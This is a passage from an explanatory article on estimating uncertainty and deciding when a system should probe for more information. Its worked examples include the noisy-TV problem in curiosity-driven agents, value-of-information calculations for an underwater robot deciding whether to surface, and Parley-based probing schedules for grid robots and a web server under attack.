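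### The noisy TV

A system can look for surprises instead of estimating the two parts. In reinforcement learning, a piece of software called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and it may explore poorly if rewards are rare. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving the agent an extra reward whenever its predictions are wrong, to encourage it to visit places it does not yet understand. But an agent can never learn to predict pure noise, so noise keeps providing the reward. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), researchers soon recognised the problem, and the first proposed solution was to reward a fall in prediction error instead.

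Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this problem in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* with an agent that had to cross a simulated maze of nine rooms to reach a goal. The agent never found the goal without the curiosity reward, but usually learned to reach it every time when the reward was included. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal after long training. An underwater robot with the same reward might stay near breaking waves because it could never predict its next sonar image.

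Newer agents still have this problem. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a widely used novelty reward spent two to four times as long in a noisy room as an agent trained to reach a goal.

One solution is to reward disagreement within an ensemble. *CIG* (2026) explains that the members come to agree about noise but still disagree about parts of the world they have not learned. They agree because they all learn the same average forecast, which is also why Young's networks agreed about the strait. Disagreement can therefore disappear while there is still something to learn. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026), disagreement in a maze task fell to less than a thousandth of an estimate based on how often the agent had visited each state.

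Another approach is to subtract the noise. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) trains a second network to predict how much error will remain in each situation once the agent has learned all it can, and rewards the agent only for error above that level. The second network can learn quickly because it only has to predict how hard a situation is, not what will happen next. In a small grid world, the method learned faster and more accurately than three alternatives. However, its estimate of the noise also includes any error that the main network is too limited to remove. If that network could not represent tides, the method would count them as noise, and the agent would stop investigating them.

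Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, return to rewarding improvement in the model. They compare the current model's error with the error they would expect from the model before its last update, so noise the model cannot learn earns no lasting reward. They tested several rewards on a simulated car in a valley, with and without an extra action that replaced the car's observations with random numbers. The table gives the share of possible states the car visited, averaged over five runs.

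| Reward | Without noise (%) | With noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, in features the agent can control | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Improvement in the model | 76.5 | 67.0 |

Rewarding improvement gave the smallest drop, but with noise it beat disagreement by only 6 points, and its results varied by about 15 points between runs. Disagreement explored more when there was no noise. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares 24 rewards.

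### Checking the estimate against real probes

Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis (2026), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration*, built an agent that explores more widely when its uncertainty is high. The agent can use any measure of uncertainty, but its performance depended on how well the chosen measure worked, so a builder needs a way to test the measure before relying on it.

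The simplest test of an epistemic estimate is whether it falls after probes that should be informative. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) runs this test on a new image classifier by training it on larger and larger sets of images, and the estimate falls. But a fall alone is weak evidence, because Young's ensemble estimate fell more than 600-fold while the networks learned nothing about the direction of the strait.

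The builder should also check whether the forecasts become more accurate for outcomes the system has not yet seen. No amount of training on data from the bay can bring the average penalty for forecasting the strait below 1 bit, but a few trips through the strait would lower it. If the estimate falls but the forecast error does not, the system has become more confident without learning anything useful.

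Total error includes noise, so a stricter test first subtracts the error that a forecaster who knew the true rate would still make. Suppose rocks turn up in 90 per cent of the places where the sonar ensemble forecasts a 60 per cent chance of rocks. The ensemble's average squared error is 0.18. A forecaster who knew the true rate would have an error of 0.09, so the excess is 0.09, somewhat more than the ensemble's epistemic estimate of 0.06.

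In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 14 methods, using images that many people had labelled. They treated the spread of labels for each image as the true label probabilities. Some methods that ranked near the top on this test ranked near the bottom on other common tests, such as detecting unfamiliar images or choosing which images to label next. They conclude that researchers should state which decision an estimate is meant to support. The builder of a robot that decides whether to take another sonar image should test whether high estimates identify the cases where another image improves the forecast.

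Young's test of whether the usual data are informative compares the true epistemic term, averaged over many simulated datasets, at two dataset sizes. The data count as informative only if the average is lower at the larger size by more than sampling error would explain. If the data are uninformative, the term may even rise. In one of Young's examples, it rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of observations grew from 2 to 32.

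The fall has to exceed 0.021 nats when the builder simulates 8,000 datasets of each size, with two possible worlds and a 5 per cent limit on false alarms. The average fall was 0.036 nats on the problem where the data were informative. To detect a fall of 0.01 nats, the builder would need about 35,000 datasets of each size.

A significant fall in the epistemic term shows that the system can learn more from the usual data, but not that those data will remove all the uncertainty. The absence of a fall is harder to interpret. The system may be learning slowly, or the term may rise before it falls. Young found a case where informative data raised the term until there were about 12 observations and only then lowered it, so a test that stopped at 12 would have missed the effect. The test requires the exact epistemic term, not an ensemble's disagreement, which can fall even when the data carry no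 information.

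## Calculating what one probe is worth

To decide whether to surface, the robot needs a good estimate of its uncertainty, but it also has to compare the cost of a fix with how much the fix is likely to improve its choice of route. Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026), in *The Last Expectation*, trace the standard method to work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961 and by Ronald Howard in 1966. The value of information is the fall in expected cost from choosing an action after a reading instead of before it. *Optimal design of observational studies* (2016) describes this value as the most a rational decision-maker should pay for the data.

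### Choosing a route past the rocks

Suppose the robot has to pass some rocks and is either on course or off course. It puts the probability of being off course at 0.2. It can take the direct route, or a detour that is safe wherever the robot is. The detour costs 10 units and a crash costs 100. On the direct route, the chance of a crash is 0.5 if the robot is off course and 0.02 if it is on course. Surfacing costs 5. (The numbers are invented, but if one unit is the cost of one move, 5 is also the price of a fix in the grid tests by Carwehl and colleagues.)

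| Route | Cost if off course | Cost if on course | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50 | 2 | 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.6 |
| Detour | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without a fix, the robot should take the detour, which costs 10. With a perfect fix, it would take the detour only when it was off course, and its expected cost would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. The fix is worth the difference, 10 − 3.6 = 6.4. Surfacing to get it costs 5, so the robot is better off by 1.4 on average.

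In general, let C be the cost, a the action and x the true state, which here is whether the robot is off course. Then

value of perfect information = minₐ E[C | a] − E[minₐ E[C | a, x]]

The first term is the expected cost of the best action without a reading. In the second term, the robot picks the best action for each state, and the outer E averages the resulting costs over the states. This assumes that the builder cares only about the average cost, so that a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 is as bad as a certain loss of 1.

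The expected saving of 6.4 units comes entirely from the case where the robot is on course, which has probability 0.8 and saves 8 units. If the robot is off course, the fix saves nothing because the robot would have taken the detour anyway. A probe is worth making only if at least one possible reading would change the action and the expected saving exceeds the probe's cost.

### A fix that is sometimes wrong

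Now suppose the fix is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the robot is on course or off. Bayes' rule gives the robot's belief after each reading.

| Reading | Probability of this reading | Chance of being off course after it | Cost of direct route | Cost of detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off course | 0.26 | 0.69 | 35.2 | 10 | Detour |
| On course | 0.74 | 0.03 | 3.3 | 10 | Direct |

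The expected cost is 0.26 × 10 + 0.74 × 3.3 = 5.04, so the fix is worth 4.96. The formula is the same as before, with the reading y in place of the true state:

value of imperfect information = minₐ E[C | a] − E[minₐ E[C | a, y]]

*Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (2024) subtracts the cost of the information from this value to decide whether a measurement is worthwhile. Here the result is 4.96 − 5 = −0.04, so the robot should not surface.

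Friedli and colleagues give an equivalent formula that averages the saving from each reading. An "off course" reading saves nothing. An "on course" reading has a probability of 0.74 and saves 10 − 3.3 = 6.7, so the average saving is 0.74 × 6.7 = 4.96, as before.

The noisy fix is worth 1.44 less than the perfect one because it can be wrong in two ways. With probability 0.02, the robot is off course but gets an "on course" reading, which costs an extra 40 and contributes 0.80 to the loss. With probability 0.08, the robot is on course but gets an "off course" reading and takes a needless detour, which costs an extra 8 and contributes 0.64.

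A fix that is right a fraction q of the time is worth 14.4q − 8, or nothing if it is right 55.6 per cent of the time or less. It has to be right 90.3 per cent of the time to cover the cost of surfacing. A builder shouldn't give much weight to a shortfall of 0.04, because estimates of uncertainty are rarely precise enough to distinguish a 0.20 chance of being off course from a 0.19 chance. At 0.19, the noisy fix would be worth 5.07 and the robot should surface.

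The conclusion about the perfect fix is less sensitive to the crash cost, since the fix is worth more than 5 for any crash cost between 70 and 187.5. Above that range, raising the crash cost makes the fix less valuable, because the direct route becomes less attractive even when the robot is on course. At a crash cost of 500, the robot should always take the detour and the fix is worth nothing. Carwehl and colleagues treat the chance of success and the cost of the mission as separate objectives, which avoids assigning a cost to a crash. Their method produces a set of policies with different trade-offs between the two objectives.

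### Large uncertainties with no value

The table varies only the probability that the robot is off course. Uncertainty is the entropy of the robot's belief about whether it is off course.

| Chance of being off course | Uncertainty (bits) | Best route without a fix | Value of perfect fix | Value of 90 per cent fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | Direct | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | Direct | 2.00 | 1.04 |
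| 0.20 | 0.72 | Detour | 6.40 | 4.96 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | Detour | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | Detour | 2.40 | 0 |

Uncertainty is greatest when the chance of being off course is one half, but the value of either fix is greatest when that chance is one sixth, where the two routes have the same expected cost. If a perfect fix costs 5, the robot should take it only if that chance is between 0.125 and 0.375.

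In the last row, the noisy fix is worth nothing although the robot is very uncertain. An "on course" reading would lower the chance of being off course from 0.70 to 0.21. That is still above one sixth, so the robot would take the detour whatever the reading.

A perfect fix can be worth more when there is less uncertainty to remove. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be on or off course, an uncertainty of 1 bit, but rocks are sparse, so the chance of a crash on the direct route is only 0.05 off course and 0.02 on course. The direct route then costs 5 or 2, which is always less than the detour, so even a perfect fix is worth nothing. Now suppose the robot carries expensive instruments and a crash would cost 2,000. The chance of being off course is only 0.02, an uncertainty of 0.14 bits, and the chance of a crash on the direct route is 0.5 off course and 0.001 on course. A perfect fix lowers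 the expected cost from 10 to 2.16, so it is worth 7.84.

A reading that has no value to a robot that interprets it correctly can still do harm if the robot simply obeys it. If the chance of being off course is 0.70, obeying the noisy fix gives an expected cost of 10.64, compared with 10 if the robot had never surfaced. Xu (2026), in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*, gives a similar example of a car considering a lane change next to a truck. A vehicle hidden by the truck cuts in 15 per cent of the time overall, but 60 per cent of the time when the truck brakes. If the car sees the truck brake and still assumes 15 per cent, it changes lanes when it should not, and it would have been safer not seeing the truck at all. Xu shows that observation cannot have negative value, on average, if the car also works out what the observation implies about the hidden vehicle. A system that does this will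 ignore a reading when acting on it would not help.

A useful fix can still turn out badly in a particular case. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) defines both the expected value of data and its actual value, which is the reduction in loss given the truth. For the robot with a 0.2 chance of being off course, the noisy fix has an expected value of 4.96 before the robot surfaces. An "on course" reading saves 8 if it is correct, but if it is wrong, the robot takes the dangerous route and its expected cost rises by 40.

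Bad news can also be valuable. *Beyond expected values* (2023) distinguishes how much a particular reading improves the decision from how much it changes the outcome the decision-maker expects. Suppose the chance of being off course is 0.05, so the robot plans to go direct at an expected cost of 4.4. An "off course" reading raises that chance to 0.32, and the robot now takes the detour, which raises its expected cost to 10. At the new probability, the direct route would have an expected cost of 17.4, so the reading was worth 7.4.

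### Repeated fixes

Suppose the robot again starts with a 0.2 chance of being off course, but stays at the surface for a second 90 per cent fix. If the errors are independent, two readings that disagree cancel out, and the chance returns to 0.2. The robot then takes the detour, which has an expected cost 1.6 lower than the direct route. The second reading changes the route only if the first was "on course" and the second is "off course". This happens 9 per cent of the time, so the second fix is worth an additional 0.09 × 1.6 = 0.144.

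A second reading is worth 0.19 after an "on course" reading but nothing after an "off course" reading, because the robot will then take the detour whatever the second reading shows. If the second reading always repeats the first one's error, it adds nothing in either case.

The next table extends the example to more readings. GPS readings share some errors, so the last column uses an assumed 80 per cent chance that every later reading repeats the first and a 20 per cent chance that all the readings are independent.

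| Readings | Total value if independent | Added by the last reading | Total value with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.96 | 4.96 | 4.96 |
| 2 | 5.10 | 0.14 | 4.99 |
| 3 | 6.00 | 0.89 | 5.17 |
| 4 | 6.04 | 0.04 | 5.18 |
| 5 | 6.28 | 0.24 | 5.22 |
| No limit | 6.40 | – | 5.25 |

Returns diminish in the long run but not at every step. The third reading adds more than the second because with three readings the robot can follow the majority. Suppose each extra reading costs 0.3. A second reading alone isn't worth taking, but a second and third together cost 0.6 and add 1.04. A robot that looks only one reading ahead would stop too soon. Agrell and colleagues report that methods for choosing engineering experiments commonly look one step ahead, and that this approach can be hard to apply when experiments differ in cost and the benefits of the expensive ones come later.

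When readings share errors, an unlimited number of them is worth 5.25, compared with 6.40 for a perfect fix. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found that the value each new source adds can fall very rapidly when the sources are positively dependent.

Even a perfect position fix leaves an expected cost of 3.6. If the robot knew in advance whether the direct route would end in a crash, it would take the detour only in the 11.6 per cent of cases where a crash would occur, and its expected cost would fall by another 2.44, to 1.16. No fix can provide that knowledge, because in the model a crash is a matter of chance once the robot's position is known. The robot should therefore not pay for a better receiver in the hope of saving those 2.44 units.

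### Information gain and decision value

The route example is small enough to work out by hand. In a real system, the builder has to find the best action for every possible reading and then average over them. Friedli and colleagues study engineering problems in which calculating the chance of failure for each reading can take a lot of computation, so analysts usually simulate a sample of readings. This works poorly when few readings would change the action. If only one reading in a thousand would, there is a 37 per cent chance that a thousand simulated readings include none. Averaging the savings would then give the probe an estimated value of zero.

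Friedli and colleagues show that a weighted combination of the two equivalent formulas can be more precise than either alone. They tested this and other sampling methods on an analytical example, a fatigue crack, and an unstable slope. The best method depended on the problem, but suitable combinations consistently made the estimates more efficient.

Many systems avoid the calculation by choosing the probe with the largest information gain, which is the expected fall in the entropy of the unknown quantity. This requires no list of actions or their losses. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that this is the right choice when the "action" is a probability forecast of the quantity of interest and the loss is logarithmic. With exact Bayesian updating, the expected fall in loss is Raiffa and Schlaifer's value of information, and under those two conditions it equals the information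 gain. The robot, however, has to choose between two routes, so a change in its forecast is useful only if it changes which route the robot chooses.

Another difficulty arose earlier with the test calls, which revealed more about the backup provider's success rate than about its next call. Young's Theorem 4 gives the exact relationship. Let J be the hidden cause, Z the reading and Y the outcome to be predicted. Then

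expected fall in epistemic uncertainty about Y = I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y)

The first term on the right is the information gain. Young calls the second term redundancy, because it is what the reading would still reveal about J to someone who already knew Y. The proof splits the information that Y and Z together give about J in two ways, depending on which comes first:

I(J; Z) + I(J; Y | Z) = I(J; Y) + I(J; Z | Y)

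Epistemic uncertainty about the outcome is I(J; Y) before the reading and averages I(J; Y | Z) after it. Rearranging the equation gives the theorem.

For the robot, J is whether it is off course, Z is the 90 per cent fix and Y is whether it would crash on the direct route. The fix gives 0.36 bits about J, but 0.24 of those are redundant, so it reduces epistemic uncertainty about the crash by only 0.12 bits. The table compares this with the result for the robot that is probably off course.

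| Measure of the 90 per cent fix | Chance of being off course 0.2 | Chance of being off course 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about position (bits) | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Information about a crash on the direct route (bits) | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Value for choosing the route | 4.96 | 0 |

A rule based on information about position would favour surfacing in the case where the fix is worthless. Subtracting the redundancy ranks the other case higher, but only slightly. Young's formula measures how much a reading improves a forecast, and it doesn't include actions or costs.

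The difference can be larger when a probe reveals details that are irrelevant to the outcome. Suppose the robot could identify which of eight equally likely types of sediment lies below it. If the hidden cause includes the sediment as well as the position, this probe gives 3 bits about that cause, compared with 0.72 for a perfect fix. But if the sediment is unrelated to whether the robot crashes, someone who already knew whether it would crash would also learn 3 bits from the probe, so Young's formula gives 3 − 3 = 0.

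The formula can give a negative result. In the earlier example of a covered coin and a hidden switch, a sensor reports whether the two match. Its reading alone gives no information about the switch, but would reveal the switch's position to someone who had seen the coin. The formula gives 0 − 1 = −1 bit, so the sensor creates 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty about the coin.

The sensor doesn't make the decision worse. Suppose a correct guess about the coin is worth 10. Guessing without either probe yields 5 on average, and neither the sensor nor a look at the switch raises that on its own. With both, the guess is always right, so the pair is worth 5. A rule that values each probe separately, whether by decision value or by the fall in epistemic uncertainty, would select neither.

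Information gain is still reasonable for shortlisting probes, or for a survey whose later uses nobody has specified. But if the robot knows which decision it faces, it should check before probing whether any likely reading would change that decision.

### Mistakes that make a probe look too good

The table shows four common errors, using the route example with a 0.2 chance of being off course. All values are before subtracting 5 for surfacing.

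| Mistake | Value the builder calculates | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a 90 per cent fix as exact | 6.40 | 4.96 |
| Treating three 90 per cent readings with shared errors as independent | 6.00 | 5.17 |
| Ignoring drift between an exact fix and the rocks | 6.40 | 4.48 |
| Ignoring a 2 per cent chance of losing the robot at the surface | 6.40 | 4.47 |

Every mistake except the one about shared errors would lead the robot to surface when it should not. Treating the noisy fix as exact loses only 0.04 here, after the cost of surfacing. If the chance of being off course were 0.35, the loss would be 1.72, because the builder would value the fix at 5.20 and send the robot up when the fix is worth only 3.28.

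The figure for drift is based on a 5 per cent chance that a robot on course at the surface drifts off course before it reaches the rocks, and no chance that it drifts back. After an "on course" fix, the direct route then has an expected cost of 4.4 instead of 2. Even a 4 per cent chance of drifting off course would make the fix worth less than its cost. The robot should therefore surface as close to the rocks as it safely can.

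The probe can also endanger the robot, because a ship could hit it at the surface. A builder who counts only time and energy will miss this risk. If losing the robot there is scored at 100, the same as a crash, the perfect fix stops being worthwhile once the chance of loss exceeds about 1.5 per cent. *Optimizing unmanned underwater vehicle surfacing* (2023) describes a planner that estimates this danger from historical ship traffic. The planner also penalizes the navigation uncertainty that builds up before each possible surfacing point. In a numerical example, it kept the path short and the surfacings few while staying within a limit on total risk.

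A builder can also undervalue a fix by counting only its benefit to the choice of route past these rocks. If the robot has other hazards to pass soon afterwards, the same fix may also help it choose a route past them.

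## Deciding when to probe during a mission

A fix goes out of date, so on a long mission the robot will probably need more than one. The builder therefore has to choose a probing policy, a rule for when or how often to surface.

### A fixed interval

Suppose the robot is mapping water temperature in open water, and the map gets worse as the robot's position error grows. Drift adds q to the variance of its position in each step. Each unit of variance costs k per step in lost map quality, and a fix costs C. Assume for now that fixes are exact. If the robot surfaces every n steps, the variance climbs from 0 to nq between fixes and averages about nq/2, so the average cost per step is

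C/n + kqn/2

The cost of fixes falls as n grows, and the cost of drift rises. The total is lowest where its derivative, −C/n² + kq/2, is zero, which gives

n = √(2C/(kq))

With C = 5, k = 0.1 and q = 1, the best interval is √100, or 10 steps.

| Steps between fixes | Cost of fixes per step | Cost of drift per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 2.60 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
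| 20 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 2.00 | 2.13 |

The rule works well even with rough estimates. If a builder overestimates the drift variance by a factor of two, the robot will surface every 7 steps instead of every 10, which raises the total cost by only 6 per cent.

Real position fixes have errors. If the error has variance r and the robot resets its position estimate using only the latest fix, the variance of that estimate grows from r to r + nq over the n steps before the next fix. This adds kr to the cost of each step, regardless of the interval between fixes. With r = 9 m², the total cost rises from 1.0 to 1.9 per step, but the best interval is still 10 steps.

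That result assumes that cost is proportional to variance, that drift adds the same variance in every step, and that each fix leaves the same variance r however recently the robot last surfaced. The last assumption fails for a Kalman filter, which combines the new reading with an old estimate that is still fairly good after a short interval. With the same numbers and independent errors, the best interval for a filter is 9 steps and the cost falls to about 1.56 per step. For a much noisier receiver, with r = 100 m², the best interval is 5 steps, because more frequent readings let the filter average out the noise. An error shared by all the fixes adds a constant cost and doesn't change the best interval.

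The harm expected from position error may be roughly proportional to the error's variance during a survey, but not when the robot is near rocks. If the rocks are 20 metres to one side of the track and the error is normally distributed, the chance that the robot has drifted onto them is 0.003 per cent when the standard deviation is 5 metres and 2.3 per cent when it is 10. Quadrupling the variance therefore makes hitting the rocks about 700 times as likely.

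The builder could instead set a limit on the risk, such as a 0.1 per cent chance that the robot has reached the rocks. The robot would then have to surface before its standard deviation exceeded the distance to the rocks divided by 3.1, so the time between surfacings would depend on that distance. After an exact fix, with q = 1 m² per step, the robot could travel for about 10 steps if the rocks are 10 metres away, 42 steps at 20 metres and 168 steps at 40 metres.

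### Planning over beliefs

A more general way to plan a mission is to model it as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the system gets readings that depend on the state but doesn't see the state itself. The builder specifies the possible states, the actions, the probabilities of each next state and each reading, and the costs. A planner looks for a policy that gives the best action for every belief the system might have.

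Let V(b) be the lowest expected cost from belief b to the end of the mission. Then

V(b) = minₐ [c(b, a) + Σ P(y | b, a) V(b′)]

Here c(b, a) is the expected immediate cost of action a, y is a reading, b′ is the belief after that action and reading, and the sum runs over all possible readings. Surfacing is an action with an immediate cost, and it is worthwhile only if the new belief leads to better actions later.

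The robot in the route example has a 0.2 chance of being off course and can get a fix, at a cost of 5, that is right 90 per cent of the time. For one group of rocks, the fix was worth 4.96, slightly less than its cost. Suppose a second, identical group lies beyond the first. The robot is either on course throughout or off course throughout, and a crash costs 100 and ends the mission.

| Plan | Expected cost |
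|---|---|
| Detour round both groups | 20.0 |
| Go direct past both | 18.2 |
| Surface first, then go direct past both after an "on course" reading and detour round both otherwise | 14.6 |

Surfacing is now clearly worthwhile, because one reading improves two decisions.

Going direct past both groups is also better than taking two detours, even though the detour was better for a single group. If the robot gets past the first group safely, its chance of being off course falls from 0.20 to 0.11, which makes the direct route the better choice at the second group. If the robot ignored this evidence and took the detour there, the expected cost would be 20.4.

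Planning like this soon requires a lot of computation. On a grid of 100 cells, the robot has only 100 possible positions, but a belief is a list of 100 probabilities. Even if the planner rounds each probability to the nearest tenth, there are about 43 trillion lists that add up to one. Carwehl and colleagues note that researchers have used POMDPs for robots and long missions, but that planning with them is computationally intractable in the worst case. Practical planners approximate, for example by considering only the beliefs the robot is likely to reach or by looking only a few steps ahead.

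### Acting and learning at once

The robot learned its course by getting past the rocks, without a separate probe. Control engineers call the general problem dual control, a term Alexander Feldbaum introduced in 1960. Each action both moves the system towards its goal and reveals something about how the system behaves. The best action may look slightly worse for the immediate goal but reveal more about the system.

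The telehealth system can learn this way. Suppose its main provider has deteriorated and now succeeds on only 60 per cent of requests. The backup either always works or never works, with equal probability, and ten requests remain. If the system considered only the next request each time, it would always use the main provider, because 60 per cent is better than 50, and would expect 6 successes. If it instead sends the first request to the backup and the backup works, it can send the rest there too and get ten successes. If the backup fails, it can send the other nine to the main provider and expect 5.4. Trying the backup first gives an expected 7.7 successes. The trial lowers the chance of success on the first request by only 10 percentage points and requires no extra test call.

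*The Uncertainty Interaction Problem in Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Cámara, Troya and colleagues, describes a news website that faces a similar choice when requests surge. The requests may come from readers or from a denial-of-service attack, which floods a site with traffic. The site can start more servers, block some clients, serve simpler content or require a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. A CAPTCHA keeps out automated traffic, and the share of visitors who solve it also indicates how much of the surge is human.

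Finding the best dual-control policy generally means planning over beliefs, which takes a lot of computation. A common shortcut is to act as though the best estimate were correct and add occasional probes. This needs much less computation, but it misses chances to learn from ordinary actions.

Other methods treat measuring as a separate action with its own cost. At each step, the system chooses a move and decides whether to measure the resulting state, which it can't otherwise observe. To simplify planning, it can choose the move as though it will know its state from the next step onwards, then check whether a measurement would improve the following moves by more than it costs. The risk is that a robot may enter a narrow channel because it planned as though it would know its position there, and then find that a position fix isn't worth the cost.

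### One interval for each place

In Parley, a method by Carwehl and colleagues, a separate controller decides when to probe, using one interval for each place. This avoids planning over beliefs. Their example is a robot that crosses a 10 × 10 grid from the lower left corner to the upper right without hitting an obstacle.

Each move goes in the intended direction 97 per cent of the time and in each of the other three directions 1 per cent of the time. The robot assumes that every move worked, so its estimated position can drift from the true one. A localisation service replaces the estimated position with the true one. The chance that every move since the last call to the service went as planned is 97 per cent after one move, 86 per cent after five and 74 per cent after ten. A move costs 1, a call to the service costs 5, and the shortest trip takes 18 moves.

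The method has five steps:

1. The movement controller works out a move for every cell in advance. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the cheapest path, with a penalty for cells near obstacles.
2. The designer models the robot, its controller and the service as a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next state from each present state. A state includes the true position, the estimated position and the number of moves since the last fix.
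3. A software tool adds the probing controller to the model. For each estimated cell, this controller has a number from 1 to 10, the number of moves to allow between fixes. The numbers are left blank at this stage.
4. An evolutionary search program, EvoChecker, fills in the numbers. It starts with a population of policies, then repeatedly keeps the better ones and varies them.
5. A model checker, PRISM, calculates each policy's probability of success and expected cost directly from the chain, without simulating sample trips.

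The model includes the robot's true position, but neither controller can use it. Including it lets the designer calculate before the mission how often a policy will fail because the position estimate is wrong. During the mission, the robot only has to look up the number for its estimated cell and compare it with its count of moves since the last fix.

There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill in the 100 numbers. The search used a population of 100 over 40 generations, so it tested about 4,000 of these combinations. It returns a set of policies, each of which beats every other on either success or cost, and the people responsible for the robot choose one. In the example, they want a success rate above 80 per cent and a cost below 100, so they take the policy with the highest success rate within that budget.

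The chosen policy has short intervals between fixes where an obstacle lies close to the planned path. In cells the robot enters only by accident, the policy uses the maximum interval of ten. Carwehl and colleagues suggest this is because the robot's position estimate is based on its moves always working, so the estimate will be one of those cells only if a fix has just located the robot there.

The model checker guarantees the calculated success rate and cost only if the model is correct. It doesn't guarantee that the search has found the best policies.

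### Results on 90 maps

Carwehl and colleagues tested the method on 90 random maps, in which each cell had about a one in three chance of containing an obstacle. They checked that every map had a clear path. They compared the method with ten schedules that took a fix at regular intervals, from every move to every tenth move. Because the search involves chance, they ran it ten times on each map.

They compared the two sets of policies by hypervolume. On a plot of success against cost, this is the area of outcomes that the policies in a set match or beat, so a larger area is better. They repeated the comparison for nine combinations of minimum success rate and maximum cost, counting only policies that met both requirements. The table shows the number of maps on which Parley was significantly better, significantly worse, or not significantly different.

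| Minimum success rate | Maximum cost 60 | Maximum cost 80 | Maximum cost 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29 better, 34 worse, 27 no difference | 36 better, 27 worse, 27 no difference | 37 better, 22 worse, 31 no difference |
| 70% | 46 better, 11 worse, 33 no difference | 48 better, 11 worse, 31 no difference | 45 better, 11 worse, 34 no difference |
| 80% | 60 better, 12 worse, 18 no difference | 54 better, 12 worse, 24 no difference | 50 better, 11 worse, 29 no difference |

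Parley was better in 405 of the 810 cases, worse in 151 and not significantly different in 254. It did best under the strictest requirements, where it was better on 60 of 90 maps. With a minimum success rate of 60 per cent and a maximum cost of 60, it was worse more often than better. The 810 cases are not independent, because they use the same 90 maps nine times.

The 151 losses are evidence against the search more than against varying the interval. The 10¹⁰⁰ policies Parley could choose include every fixed interval (a fixed interval of four moves is the policy with a 4 in every cell), so a perfect search would never do worse than the fixed intervals. A builder could probably prevent most of the losses by including the ten fixed policies in the starting population and discarding one only when the search found something better.

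Hypervolume also tends to favour a set with more policies, because they cover more of the possible trade-offs. The fixed intervals supply at most ten, so part of Parley's advantage may come from having more policies. Carwehl and colleagues also measured how evenly the policies were spread across the trade-offs, and Parley's were significantly more even in 796 of the 810 cases. An even spread helps someone choose a policy, but neither measure gives the saving on a typical mission. A builder who already knows the required success rate should compare the lowest-cost policy of each kind that meets it.

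### A robot with a weak wheel and a server under attack

Carwehl and colleagues also applied Parley to a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator. The robot had to cross an area 21 metres square, which they divided into a 7 × 7 grid. Its left wheel ran at 99 per cent power, so it gradually veered off course. It had no sensors and could correct its estimated position and heading only by calling a localisation service. To estimate the probabilities for the Markov chain, they recorded many runs in which the simulated robot moved at random until it crashed or left the area.

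Parley found 30 policies with different trade-offs, compared with five from fixed intervals. These results come from the Markov chain, and the paper doesn't report how often the simulated robot completed its mission under these policies. The axis labels on its plot appear to be swapped, but the values suggest that even the best policy succeeded only about a quarter of the time.

The wheel pulls the robot the same way on every move, but the Markov chain treats the resulting errors as random, much as the model without tides did. If the robot learned how strongly it veers, it could steer to compensate, which would probably help more than a better schedule of position fixes.

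The other test, from *Uncertainty reduction in self-adaptive systems* (2018), was a web server and its database. Moreno, Cámara and colleagues argued there that self-adaptive systems could already take uncertainty into account but lacked ways to decide when to reduce it. In the test, an attacker may break into the web server and then move on to the database, which holds sensitive data. An intrusion detector raises alerts but can be wrong. The system can ignore an alert, restore the web server, restore both machines, or scan the web server to find out whether it is compromised.

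Carwehl and colleagues vary both the cost of restoring the machines, because downtime is less disruptive at night, and the detector's reliability, because its rules go out of date. The next table uses invented numbers to show why both matter, and it omits the option of restoring both machines. Ignoring a real break-in costs 50, and an exact scan costs 3.

| Cost of restoring | Chance of a break-in | Ignore | Restore | Scan, then restore if necessary | Best choice |
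|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (day) | 0.02 | 1 | 20 | 3.4 | Ignore |
| 20 (day) | 0.30 | 15 | 20 | 9 | Scan |
| 20 (day) | 0.90 | 45 | 20 | 21 | Restore |
| 4 (night) | 0.30 | 15 | 4 | 4.2 | Restore |

During the day, the scan is worth running only when the system is fairly unsure whether a break-in happened. At night, with the same uncertainty, it is better to restore the server without scanning first.

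In this test, Parley set scanning thresholds instead of scanning intervals. It found 139 trade-offs between the cost of database infections and the cost of restarts and scans. The comparison system had only one policy, which ignored the changing cost of restoring and the detector's reliability, so this was an easier comparison for Parley than the one against ten fixed intervals.

### Larger maps

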